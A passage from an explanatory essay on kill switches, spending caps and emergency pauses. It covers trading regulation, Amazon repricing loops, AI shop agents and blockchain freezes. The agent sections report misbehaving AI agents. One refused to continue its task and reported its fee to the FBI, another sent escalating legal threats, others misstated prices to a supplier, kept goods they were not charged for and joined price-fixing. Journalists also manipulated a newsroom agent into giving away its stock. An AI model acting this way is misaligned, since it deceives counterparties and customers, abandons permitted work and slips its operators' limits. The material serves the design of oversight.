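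The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires trading firms to have their own kill switch, which must be able to immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders on every venue it uses. A firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one faulty program and leave the others running. At Knight, for example, SMARS generated roughly 1% of US share trading, while the whole firm handled about 10%, so switching off the firm would have interrupted a great deal of unaffected business.

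In *Kill functionality* (2017), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, allows firms to use a mixture of switches and procedures rather than a literal button. A single decision must still be able to withdraw all orders or any subset of them.

EU trading venues have similar powers over their members. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires a venue to be able to suspend a firm on its own initiative, or at the request of the firm, its clearing member or the regulator. The central counterparty, which stands between buyers and sellers to guarantee their trades, can also request a suspension if its rules allow it. The venue must be able to cancel a firm's waiting orders when the firm asks and is technically unable to cancel them itself, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the venue's operator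 or the regulator has suspended the firm.

| Control | Who can use it | Threshold | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pre-trade limits | The broker, through automatic checks | Credit or capital limits chosen by the broker; price, size and duplicate checks | Orders that have not yet reached an exchange |
| Nasdaq kill switch | The trading firm, or its clearing firm with permission | A daily dollar total chosen by the firm | New orders and nearly all open orders on one Nasdaq market |
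| NYSE risk controls | The trading firm and its clearing firm, in advance | Maximum order size or value; a daily dollar total | New orders, or existing orders too, as chosen |
| EU firm's kill switch | The trading firm | No fixed amount; an emergency measure | Any or all of its unexecuted orders, on any venue |
| EU venue's kill switch | The venue, including at others' request | No fixed amount | The firm's unexecuted orders on that venue; suspension also blocks new ones |

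None of these controls closes a position. When Knight stopped sending orders, it still had the shares it had bought and owed those it had sold, and their prices kept moving. EU venues must be able to cancel completed trades when their own trading systems malfunction, but the regulation does not require this when the malfunction is at a member firm.

### The unhedged position

The main objection to a kill switch is that it may stop a firm's trading halfway through a hedge. Many trading firms hedge by buying one thing and selling another, so that a general rise or fall in prices hardly affects them. A firm stopped between the two trades is exposed to those price changes.

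The way exchanges measure exposure makes this more likely. NYSE's daily limit, as another SEC document defines it, counts both purchases and sales as positive amounts. Suppose a firm with a $30 million limit buys $20 million of shares in a fund, then starts to hedge by selling the shares that the fund holds. After $10 million of sales, its total reaches $30 million, and its next sale triggers the switch. The firm still has $10 million unhedged, and a 2% fall in the market would cost it about $200,000. Another $10 million of sales would have removed most of the risk, but the exchange counts sales as additional exposure. Nasdaq's total is also gross, and it does not subtract trades that are later cancelled.

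A firm could avoid this by setting a higher limit, but that would allow more damage in a real malfunction. Nasdaq also emails the firm when trading passes 50%, 75%, 85%, 90% and 95% of the limit, which gives an ordinary firm time to complete its hedge or raise the limit. These warnings would have done little for Knight, whose positions grew by an average of almost $2.5 million a second. With a $100 million limit and all its trading on one market, Knight would have received the first email about 20 seconds before the stop. Warnings are therefore good protection against false alarms but cannot replace an automatic stop.

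Another answer is a partial stop, such as a cancel-only mode, in which a firm can withdraw orders but not place new ones. NYSE's option to block new orders is similar, and should leave in place any order already waiting to complete a hedge. Nasdaq's options exchange lets firms ask to cancel only some of their orders and quotes, according to WatersTechnology's *Nasdaq Launches Options Trading Kill Switches in Wake of Data Outages*. Neither measure lets the firm place a new hedging order. An exchange could in principle accept only orders that reduce a position, but it often cannot tell which orders those are because it sees only the trades on its own market.

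A firm that uses Nasdaq's switch may still be able to finish its hedge on exchanges run by other companies, because the switch doesn't affect them. A faulty program can keep trading there for the same reason. EU rules require firms to have alternative arrangements for managing their outstanding orders and positions, and to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading. Using the switch is much less risky for a firm that has tested a backup connection than for one that can trade only through the system it has just turned off.

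Trading can also restart quickly. A firm that triggers Nasdaq's switch has to phone the exchange's trading desk to have its limit reset. The EU also requires a throttle that disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee turns it back on. Both rules require someone to act before trading restarts, but neither requires the firm to show that it has found the fault. At Knight, restarting too soon could have done as much harm as hastily removing the new code did.

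The risk of an unhedged position seems to me a reason to design the switch carefully rather than go without one. A firm with a faulty router is already acquiring positions it doesn't want, and Knight eventually lost about $10 million for each minute it kept trading. The objection is strongest when a switch halts a healthy firm during a market panic, because a missing hedge can then be expensive and other firms may be unwilling to trade.

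### AI agents and the same duties

Regulators have begun to apply these duties to AI. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) notes that existing rules do not specifically address AI, but says that firms should take it into account when they set pre-trade limits. It mentions firms that use generative AI or other machine learning to produce trading signals, which conventional software then acts on, often without human intervention.

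Several of its recommendations would have caught Knight's fault. Firms should check the combined size of child orders against the parent order to prevent loops. ESMA also distinguishes soft blocks, which traders can override after a warning, from hard blocks, which they cannot. Firms must have hard blocks, and traders should not be able to get around them by splitting an order. An AI agent that can retry a rejected order in a different form would presumably need the same restriction.

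ESMA also wants firms that buy their algorithms from a supplier to be able to suspend them without the supplier's consent. A firm whose agent runs on another company's model can do this by cutting the agent's connection to the market, even if it has no control over the model. ESMA's expectation that algorithms should be explainable may be harder to meet with a large neural network, but limits on order size and repetition work even if no one understands why the agent placed an order.

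In the United States, FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) added a section on generative AI. It warns that agents may act without human approval or exceed their intended authority, and that their actions can be hard to audit, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*. Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) adds that agents may require new forms of oversight, such as tracking what they do and restricting which systems they can use. FINRA was still gathering information in January 2026, when it asked member firms how they were approaching agents, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026). A broker that lets an agent send orders to an exchange must still apply the limits in Rule 15c3-5.

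## Repricing loops and overspending agents

Rule 15c3-5 applies only to brokers, so sellers who let software set their prices on Amazon have to choose suitable limits themselves or do without. Many of these sellers use repricing tools, which track competitors' prices and adjust the seller's own. In 2011 two of these programs pushed the price of a biology book above $23 million, and in 2014 a fault in another tool put sellers' stock on sale for a penny an item.

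### How a biology book reached $23.7 million

In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen says a colleague in his laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, which was out of print. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen followed the two sellers of the new copies, profnath and bordeebook, for more than a week. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.99830 times bordeebook's, slightly undercutting it. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Eisen suspects that bordeebook charged more because it didn't have the book and would have to buy a copy elsewhere to fill an order.

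Suppose bordeebook charges P at the start of a round. Profnath moves to 0.99830 × P, and bordeebook answers with 1.270589 times that:

New price = 1.270589 × 0.99830 × P ≈ 1.268 × P

After n rounds the price is P × 1.268ⁿ, so a $100 book passes $1 million when n exceeds ln 10,000 ÷ ln 1.268, or about 38.7. The book costs roughly $840,000 after 38 rounds and $1,065,000 after 39, which takes less than six weeks at one round a day. Eisen's figures fit this growth closely, with eight rounds taking the price from the $3,536,675.57 he saw early on to within $100 of its 18 April peak.

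Neither seller's rule looks absurd by itself. The price soared because the product of the two multipliers was above 1. If it had been below 1, the price would have fallen. A seller who checked only its own settings could easily have missed this. On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97.

A maximum price in either program would have ended the loop. If profnath's price had been capped at $200, bordeebook's would have stopped rising at $254.12. The loop probably cost the sellers very little, because hardly anyone would pay millions for a textbook, but prices that are mistakenly set too low do attract buyers.

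### The penny sale of December 2014

On Friday 12 December 2014, shoppers on Amazon's British site found independent sellers' goods priced at 1p. Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) dates the fault to between 7 and 8 p.m. and traces it to RepricerExpress, a tool that its maker advertised as "risk free and safe in every way". According to Bold (2014), the company needed a few more hours to restore the old prices where it could.

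Accounts of the cause differ. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) describes a self-reinforcing loop that repriced goods down to a penny, while Channel 4 News describes goods that went on sale at minimum prices. Two programs that each undercut the other by profnath's 0.17% would need about 2,700 rounds to take a £100 item down to 1p, so if there was a loop, it either ran very fast or made much larger cuts.

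Amazon said it cancelled the "vast majority" of the orders and would review those it had already processed, according to Engadget's *Amazon UK glitch sells thousands of products for a penny* (2014). But some goods had already left the warehouse, and EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch* reports that some shoppers would get their bargains while others received cancellations.

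The sellers bore the loss, at least at first. Go2Games, a video game retailer, had already shipped goods worth £10,990.78. One merchant told EcommerceBytes that he had lost £100,000 of stock within two hours, though early estimates like this may include orders that Amazon later cancelled. City A.M.'s *Small businesses make plea to Amazon customers over 1p glitch* quotes a seller who expected to go out of business if neither Amazon nor RepricerExpress paid.

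Cancelling orders also hurt sellers. Amazon scores them partly on how many orders they cancel, and City A.M. reports that the mass cancellation automatically lowered their ratings. RepricerExpress assured them that Amazon would not penalise their accounts. An operator that plans to cancel thousands of orders to protect sellers should probably exempt those orders from its scoring before cancelling them.

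Sellers could stop the sale by taking their shops offline, but only if they knew about it. Martin Le Corre, who sold toys and games, found out when a competitor phoned him. He had 1,600 orders by the end of the hour, and Amazon had already marked orders worth more than £30,000 as dispatched when he closed the shop. A minimum price would have worked without anyone having to notice the error, provided it did not depend on the faulty tool. As at Knight Capital, a check that runs before the faulty component cannot catch that component's errors. The safest place for a price floor is the marketplace's own system, which can reject a 1p listing whatever the repricing tool sends.

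### Vending-Bench and its breakdowns

A language-model agent that runs a shop can fail in many more ways than a repricing tool, which follows one rule, because the agent also orders stock, writes to suppliers and decides what to do when a delivery is late. Backlund and Petersson built a simulation to study this (*Vending-Bench*, 2025). They founded Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses.

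The agent gets $500 and a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day. It finds wholesalers by web search and orders from them by email, and another language model writes the wholesalers' replies. A sub-agent does the physical work of stocking the machine and collecting cash. Sales depend on price, weather and the day of the week. The run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent cannot pay the daily fee for 10 days in a row.

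These tests date from February 2025, and the models they used are long out of date. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average net worth of $2,217.93 over five runs, but sold nothing in its worst run. One person who tried the test once finished with $844.05.

Most breakdowns began when the agent received an email with an expected delivery date and assumed on that morning that the goods had arrived. When it tried to stock the machine, it got an error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then declared the business closed instead of checking again later, as a person would have. When it noticed that it was still being charged the $2 fee, it reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. It refused to continue when the simulation prompted it to.

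OpenAI's o3-mini stalled because it typed the command to advance to the next day as ordinary text, which did nothing. It repeated this mistake for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of cheating it and sent him daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

By the time Sonnet was writing to the FBI, it had lost $24, or 12 days of fees, which was too little to trigger a spending cap. The bankruptcy rule is also slow, because an idle agent can pay the $2 daily fee for 250 days and then go another 10 days without paying before the rule ends the run. A rule based on the number of days without a sale or a successful restocking would have caught the problem much sooner.

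Backlund and Petersson found little sign that agents break down when their memory fills up. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167, and agents with larger memories did worse. The length of a run is therefore a poor guide to when an agent will break down, so an operator has to watch what the agent does.

An agent that seems lost may also recover, which is a reason to pause its run rather than end it. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that its business had failed and stopped doing anything useful. More than 800 messages later, it rechecked the date of an old email, found that the goods had arrived, and made some sales. Such recoveries were rare, but a pause would keep one possible and give a person time to tell the agent about the delivery.

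### Better results and worse conduct in 2026

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is harder than the original. The run lasts a simulated year, some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. The agent fails if it cannot pay the fee for more than 10 days in a row. Its score is its bank balance at the end.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (24 September 2026) shows OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the lead with an average of $15,515. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6 Sol made $14,428, xAI's Grok 4.7 made $10,537 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235. The leading models work steadily all year, so the best agents no longer break down as agents did in 2025. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000.

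The newer agents cause trouble while making money. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its old distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for. Claude Opus 5 had proposed or joined price-fixing schemes in all six of its games against other agents, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across those games. A spending cap does not stop an agent from keeping money it owes. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test of vending agents, argues that outcomes such as the final balance explain little about why an agent succeeds or fails.

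The agents' running costs are a separate problem. One simulated year costs $810 in model fees with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Astra's fees exceed the $500 the simulated shop starts with, but they are not charged to the shop, whereas a real shopkeeper would have to pay them. An agent can stay within its stock budget and still run up a large bill deciding what to buy.

### Project Vend and other real shops

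Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a test with real goods, in which the company and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, and staff talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes for a fraction of their value, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*.

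In a second phase, newer models ran shops in San Francisco, New York and London, and Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Better models were part of the reason, but HackerNoon's *We Let an AI Run a Business* also credits procedures that made the agent check its costs before quoting a price.

Anthropic also gave the shop agent a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. HackerNoon reports that discounts fell by 80% and free items by half. But refunds tripled, and the manager approved requests for lenient treatment eight times as often as it refused them. A supervisor built on the same kind of model will probably share the weaknesses of the agent it supervises, so it is a poor substitute for a fixed limit.

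An AI agent that ran a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom in late 2025 had a fixed spending limit. At first a person had to approve each order. Later the agent could make single purchases of up to $80 from a budget of $1,000, according to Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*. Almost 70 journalists then tried to manipulate it. One spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and another cited a made-up company rule. The agent gave away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), a live fish.

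A PlayStation 5 costs several times the $80 cap, so presumably either a person approved the purchase or the cap failed. Even a perfect cap would not have stopped the agent from setting its selling prices to zero. The $1,000 budget limited the damage more, because it kept the agent from continuing to buy stock to give away.

Budgets have since grown. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026. Its agent, Luna, has a company credit card, had $100,000 to start the business and hires human staff. An automatic system alerts Andon Labs, whose staff can step in, when Luna breaks a rule in its instructions. Luna still lost track of its own attendance policy while one worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts, and Andon Labs had to prompt it to look the policy up. Alerts and caps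 react to what an agent does, so an agent that neglects its job may trigger neither.

### Caps on prices, spending, calls and repetition

Vendors now sell kill switches for agents, but a person or program has to notice a problem before using one. A cap works even if nobody is watching. Caps differ in what they count, and each would have helped in only some of these cases.

| Limit | What it counts | Where it would have helped | What it misses |
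|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest price | The price of each listing | The $23.7 million book; the penny sale | Money lost through refunds |
| Cap on one purchase | The value of one order | A single extravagant order | Many small orders |
| Cap on total spending | All money spent on a task or in a day | An agent that keeps restocking goods it gives away | Stock the shop already owns |
| Cap on calls | Requests to the model or to other software | o3-mini's 1,300 useless messages | One expensive mistake |
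| Cap on repeated actions | Similar actions with no progress between them | Haiku's daily threats | Harm that takes a new form each time |

A cap on repetition is the hardest to define. Haiku's letters were all worded differently, so a check for identical messages would have missed them. Counting emails to one supplier since the last delivery would have worked better. But a crude counter would also stop a vending agent that is working properly, since it ends the day 365 times in a simulated year. A sensible rule resets the count whenever something useful happens, such as a sale.

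A spending limit is also more reliable when the payment system enforces it than when the agent does. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which Claude agents traded with one another, a user told an agent to buy one thing for under $5. The agent followed this instruction and offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. But an instruction restrains an agent only as long as the agent follows it, and the newsroom agent had instructions to make a profit. A payment system that refuses anything over $5 would enforce the limit even if someone talked the agent into trying to spend more.

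### Payment credentials with limits

A payment credential can carry its own limits, like the allowance for the running shoes, which worked at only one shop and soon expired. If the same $120 were a monthly allowance for any shop, the customer could lose that much every month until someone cancelled it. Limits on separate credentials also add up. A customer who gives five agents $120 each could lose $600, just as a trading firm with a separate limit on each Nasdaq market could exceed the total it intended.

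Google's Agent Payments Protocol lets customers who won't be present at checkout set conditions on an agent's purchases in advance, in signed mandates. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced designs built on tokens, the substitute card numbers already common in phone payments. Visa's Intelligent Commerce programme lets customers set spending limits and conditions, which Visa can check when the agent tries to pay. Mastercard's Agent Pay requires agents to register and issues tokens for them, so that a bank can tell whether the agent or the customer made a purchase.

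The bank that issued the card or the payment network can cancel one agent's token and leave the card working. To do this, the customer would normally ask the bank or use the app that holds the token. A shop can refuse the token but cannot cancel it elsewhere, and the agent's host can delete only its own copy.

Signed mandates are harder to revoke. A signature stays mathematically valid after the customer changes their mind, so cancelling a mandate works only if the shop or payment provider checks whether it is still in force. A short expiry time is a useful backup because an hour-long mandate lapses even if every other safeguard fails.

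### A hard cap or a question

A hard cap can leave a task half finished. Suppose a café owner gives an agent $900 to buy an espresso machine and a grinder. The agent buys a machine for $640 and then finds that the only suitable grinder costs $290. The total would be $930, so the payment system blocks the second purchase, and the owner has a machine but no grinder. With a warning instead of a hard cap, the owner could have approved the extra $30, as most people gladly would.

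The agent could avoid this by pricing both items before it orders either. It would then learn that the total exceeds the cap while it could still choose a cheaper machine. This doesn't always work, because prices change and some costs, such as delivery, may appear only at checkout. But it removes much of the objection to hard caps and takes almost no extra work.

A warning doesn't limit spending if the agent keeps buying while it waits for an answer, but if the agent stops, the grinder may sell out overnight. People who receive too many requests may start to approve them without reading, and someone who has manipulated the agent can also manipulate the explanation it gives. In the penny sale, one seller received 27 orders a minute on a Friday evening, so even a prompt reply would have come after hundreds of orders.

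It makes sense to use both a warning and a hard cap, with enough room between them for a person to respond. Suppose an agent may spend $10 a minute and its owner usually answers within half an hour. The agent could spend $300 in that time, so if the hard cap is $1,000, the warning should come at $700. While waiting for an answer, the agent might reasonably continue to make purchases that the owner can easily return, but it should not make non-refundable ones. Only the owner should be able to raise the cap.

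## Emergency pauses on blockchain trading platforms

A spending cap works because a bank or payment network stands between the agent and the money. Many blockchain trading platforms have no such intermediary. A blockchain is a record of accounts and transactions that many computers maintain, and the operators of those computers, called validators, add new transactions. Traders use smart contracts, programs on the blockchain that hold and move funds under fixed rules. US exchanges could cancel trades after the flash crash, but normally nobody can do that on a blockchain. Developers therefore often give smart contracts an emergency pause, which can limit a theft in progress.

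### How a pause works

OpenZeppelin's *Pausable*, a ready-made component for contract developers, has a true-or-false value that an authorised party can flip and a check that blocks selected operations during a pause. Developers have to choose those operations in advance, because nobody can add the check during an attack unless they also made the contract's code replaceable.

A pause that blocked every operation would trap users' money. On the exchange Balancer, some users deposit tokens in shared pools and others trade against those pools. According to Balancer's *Emergency Pause*, a pause stops trading and new deposits, but depositors can still withdraw, and whoever pauses the exchange gains no access to their funds. Maple Finance's *Emergency Pause* describes finer controls. Authorised staff can pause the whole platform, a single contract, or everything except one named function, leaving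 that function available for a repair.

Anyone who uses the switch needs a cryptographic key. Many teams use a multisig, an account that acts only when enough of its key holders sign. Requiring more signatures makes it harder for one dishonest person to pause the exchange, but collecting them takes longer, especially at night. Balancer's developers worried about this delay when they launched its second version, so they also gave the power to pause trading to an account controlled by a handful of people in different time zones.

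### Five scopes and three kinds of authority

Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, classify emergency powers by how much they stop and who can use them. They distinguish five scopes, from a whole network down to single accounts. Authority may lie with key holders, who can act as soon as enough of them sign. It may lie with a delegated council, which has limited powers under a mandate, or with a collective vote of token holders or validators. The two choices are independent, which gives 15 combinations. These are some of their examples:

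| Scope | What stops | Example | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Every transaction on a blockchain | Berachain's halt, November 2025 | Validators, classed as key holders |
| Asset | Chosen tokens | Gnosis stopped major tokens from leaving for other blockchains, November 2025 | A council |
| Protocol | One application | Radiant Capital's pause on three blockchains, October 2024 | A council |
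| Module | One feature of an application | MakerDAO's restrictions on swaps of the USDC stablecoin, March 2023 | A collective vote |
| Account | Chosen addresses | Sonic's freeze of suspected attackers, November 2025 | Key holders |

An operator that has not yet identified an attacker can start with a broad stop and narrow it later. In December 2025, an attacker created counterfeit tokens on the Flow blockchain and extracted about $3.9 million. Validators halted the whole network, then restricted 1,060 addresses, under 0.01% of all accounts. Other users' transactions remained valid.

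The boundaries between the categories are blurry. Elem and Talmon list Tether's freezes of its dollar-backed token under both asset and account scope. They count validators who act together as key holders at Berachain but as a delegated council at Sui, another blockchain. Authority can also be disputed. When the crypto exchange Bybit listed VeChain among blockchains with hidden freezing powers, VeChain replied that its blocklist was based on a community vote in 2019. A blocklisted user can't move funds with or without a vote, but a vote gives others some chance to object.

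### What an emergency power costs

Elem and Talmon compare these arrangements by their expected cost:

Expected cost = C + Σ p(h) × [T × D(h) + B]

C is the standing cost, which the platform bears even if nobody uses the power, because some users and investors will distrust an exchange that someone can switch off. The sum is over the possible types of incident h. For each type, p(h) is its probability in the period considered, D(h) is the damage it does per hour, T is the number of hours needed to contain it, and B is the cost of the disruption to everyone else.

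Suppose a platform faces one type of attack, which does $20 million of damage an hour, and any pause costs uninvolved users $2 million. Key holders would contain the attack in half an hour, but their power has a standing cost of $1.0 million a year. A council would need an hour and a quarter and has a standing cost of $0.4 million. With p as the yearly probability of an attack, the costs in millions of dollars are:

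Key holders: 1.0 + p × (0.5 × 20 + 2) = 1.0 + 12p

Council: 0.4 + p × (1.25 × 20 + 2) = 0.4 + 27p

The council is cheaper than key holders when 15p is less than 0.6, which means an annual probability p below 4%. At 2%, the council costs $0.94 million and key holders cost $1.24 million. At 10%, the council costs $3.1 million and key holders cost $2.2 million. Disruption is the same under both, so the difference depends only on speed and distrust.

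These figures are invented. Elem and Talmon calculate the standing cost as market value × discount rate × (1 − s), where s is the average tone of users' comments on a scale from −1 to 1. A platform worth $100 million, with a 1% discount and neutral comments, has the $1.0 million cost above. They used a program to score the tone of 271 posts and reported an average of +0.028. That is the average of ten group averages, and counting every post equally gives about +0.007. Both are close to neutral, and neither is evidence that comments affect what a platform is worth. Elem and Talmon accept that designers cannot observe these costs with much confidence, yet the result is sensitive to them. Halving the gap between the two standing costs from $0.6 million to $0.3 million would lower the break-even probability from 4% to 2%.

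In the formula, damage also grows for as long as the attack lasts, but a thief cannot take more than the contract holds. If the contract in the example held $8 million, it would be empty after 24 minutes, before even the key holders acted. The council would then be cheaper at any probability, and having no pause at all might be cheaper still. Some attacks take only a single transaction, which leaves no time to respond. For these, Elem and Talmon describe a newer tool called the Credible Layer, which simulates each transaction and drops any that would break the platform's rules. They say it has zero false positives by construction, but a badly written rule could still block a harmless trade.

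The formula counts disruption as a one-off cost, on the grounds that a three-hour pause is not three times as disruptive as a one-hour pause. That may be true for people who can wait, but a trader halfway through a hedge is exposed to price changes for the whole pause. The formula also counts disruption only when there is a real incident, so it leaves out the disruption from false alarms unless the designer includes it in the standing cost.

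### What the incident records show

Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. They excluded cases that no pause could have prevented, such as the collapse of the FTX exchange, and cases where intervention was not technically feasible. That left 601 incidents with losses of $9.6 billion. Somebody used an emergency power in 130 of these, and they examined 52 well-documented interventions closely.

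| Who acted | Cases | Typical time to contain | Average containment success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Delegated council | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Collective vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

The times are plausible, since gathering more people takes longer. They are measured from the first credible alert, so they exclude the time an attack goes unnoticed, which was six days in the $625 million theft from the Ronin bridge. The success rates are much harder to interpret, because the key holders are the fastest to act but have the lowest success rate.

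The five votes concerned the 2016 Ethereum fork, a fork of Gnosis Chain, MakerDAO's stablecoin swaps, VeChain's blocklist and the recovery of stolen funds on Sui. (A fork is a change to a blockchain's rules, here to recover stolen money.) On Gnosis Chain and Sui, validators or other officials had already frozen the funds, so the vote only decided what to do with them. Elem and Talmon acknowledge this and read the high rate as a sign of successful recovery rather than quick containment. The council figure is also fragile, because moving one fully successful case out of the nine would lower the average from 54.4% to 48.7%.

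The incidents are also far from a random sample. The 130 with an intervention make up 22% of the 601 but account for 78% of the losses, probably because people are readier to use emergency powers in big thefts. Only well-documented cases could be studied closely, and a council that paused an exchange for an hour in a false alarm may not have published much about it. The records are therefore little help in estimating how often false alarms occur.

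Elem and Talmon also claim that their results support narrow interventions. Interventions aimed at accounts or single features had an average success rate of 43.5% and a median time of 90 minutes, compared with 40.4% and 114 minutes for those aimed at whole platforms or networks. These figures suggest that narrow interventions work about as well, but they don't show that fewer people are disrupted, because Elem and Talmon used scope as a stand-in for disruption rather than measuring it. An operator also has to identify an account before freezing it, so the narrow interventions may have been used in easier cases.

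A more basic problem is that their own test counts against their claim that losses follow a power law, a distribution in which a few enormous values dominate. They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the data and the proposed curve. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the data came from the curve. They read their p-value of below 0.001 as confirmation, but a value that low is strong evidence that the curve does not fit. Losses are still very concentrated, with fewer than 50 incidents responsible for about 80% of the total, so a designer can plan for rare, huge thefts without assuming a power law.

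### Balancer's expired pause windows

Like some other platforms, Balancer deliberately let its emergency power lapse. The main contract of its second version, launched in 2021, could be paused only in its first three months, after which Balancer called it "unstoppable". Later pools had six-month windows. *Payload PR*, a 2024 proposal to Balancer's token holders, argued that six months was too short, because a pause could have prevented all the losses in a 2023 theft. It introduced a sixth version of Balancer's stable pools, which hold tokens that should trade at nearly the same price, and gave this version a four-year pause window.

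Even after the new version came out, nobody could pause the old version 5 pools, and depositors would have had to move their tokens themselves to get the longer protection. In January 2025, Hypernative (2025), a firm that monitors blockchains for attacks, proposed that Balancer let it pause the newer pools directly, through the account of Balancer's emergency council. It later cited that permission in describing its response to the November theft.

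On 3 November 2025, an attacker exploited a rounding error in both version 5 and version 6 of Balancer's pools. According to ForkLog, the contract rounded some values down during swaps, and the attacker let the small errors accumulate until they distorted the pool's balances. In an announcement quoted in Rekt's *Balancer*, Balancer put the attack at about 7:48 a.m. UTC. Hypernative's system automatically paused the version 6 pools. The version 5 pools suffered most of the damage, and SecurityWeek confirms that the affected ones were outside their pause window.

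The same flaw affected two very similar products on the same morning, and only one of them could be paused, so this is unusually good evidence for keeping the power to pause. Even so, an active pause window might not have saved everything in version 5. BlockSec explains that the core exploit took place in one transaction and the withdrawal in another. A pause that leaves withdrawals open for depositors might not have stopped the second transaction. It should still have helped against later attackers. BlockSec found that copycats repeated the exploit on other blockchains within minutes.

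AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack* reports Balancer's final count of $121.1 million stolen and $45.7 million recovered or protected, and concludes by subtraction that the attackers kept $75.4 million. But $19.3 million of the $45.7 million was in version 6 pools that the pause protected, so the attackers presumably never had it. Excluding that amount, $26.4 million was recovered and the attackers kept about $94.7 million, nearly the same as the $94.8 million theft that Elem and Talmon cite.

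The largest recovery came from StakeWise, which issues some of the stolen tokens. About 90 minutes after the attack began, its seven-member emergency multisig destroyed $20.7 million of tokens in the attacker's wallet and issued replacements to an account it controlled. It recovered only 73.5% of one of the two tokens. StakeWise needed neither a pause nor a court order, but the same power could, in principle, have let seven people take the tokens from anyone.

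When nobody could pause a pool, friendly hackers tried to take the money before thieves did. Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, put these rescues at about $8 million. Balancer and the security firm Certora recovered roughly half of that from pools that no thief had yet attacked. Judging by the block numbers in the proposal, Certora's rescue on Ethereum came about nine days after the first theft there, so some depositors' money was at risk for more than a week.

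Depositors then had to wait for their tokens. Independent rescuers could claim a 10% bounty from what they saved, and Balancer proposed that depositors claim the rest within 180 days and sign a release from liability. Some objected that Balancer could simply send people their own money. A co-author answered that many accounts were probably abandoned and that unclaimed funds might later go to other victims.

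Other operators took measures that Balancer could not. The validators of Berachain, which hosted an exchange built on Balancer's code, stopped the entire blockchain about two hours into the attack, according to Rekt. This also blocked transactions by people who had never used the exchange. Polygon's validators refused the attacker's transactions but continued to process everyone else's.

### Sonic's freeze and the missing 78.5%

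Sonic, another blockchain, froze the attacker's account. The attacker had taken about $3 million in a token called stS from Beets, an exchange that also used Balancer's code. MEXC's *Sonic initiates security mechanisms to counter potential attacks on the Beets protocol* (2025) reports that Sonic received an alert at 3:45 a.m. US Eastern time on 3 November and, within two hours, activated a freeze mechanism it had planned for a later upgrade.

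*The Notorious Bug Digest #6* (Merhej, Lei and Gingu, 2026) explains that the freeze set the account's balance of Sonic's own currency to zero and prevented it from receiving more. The attacker could no longer send transactions, because each one costs a fee in that currency. But stS, like many tokens, also lets its holder authorise a transfer by signing a message that another account can submit and pay for, and the freeze didn't affect those signatures.

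The attacker used this route eight days later, on 11 November, according to MEXC's *Balancer hackers used the Permit authorization to transfer 195 frozen STS tokens* (2025). Elem and Talmon put the loss at 78.5% of the funds. bitbank's *Sonic Labs、11月に発生したBeetsのエクスプロイト被害で50万ドル超を回収* reports that Sonic recovered more than $500,000 and shared it among the victims in proportion to their losses.

Sonic acted quickly and chose the right account, but it blocked payment of the transaction fee rather than transfers of the token. Merhej and colleagues conclude that freezes belong in the token's own contract, which every transfer has to pass through. That design would have closed the gap, but it would also have given the token's issuer a permanent power over its holders. Tether has that power and used it in January 2026 to freeze $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company. The eight-day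 delay also suggests a simpler precaution. After using a new freeze for the first time, an operator can try to move a small sum out of a frozen test account by every route the token allows.

### Sui's freeze and the 90.9% vote

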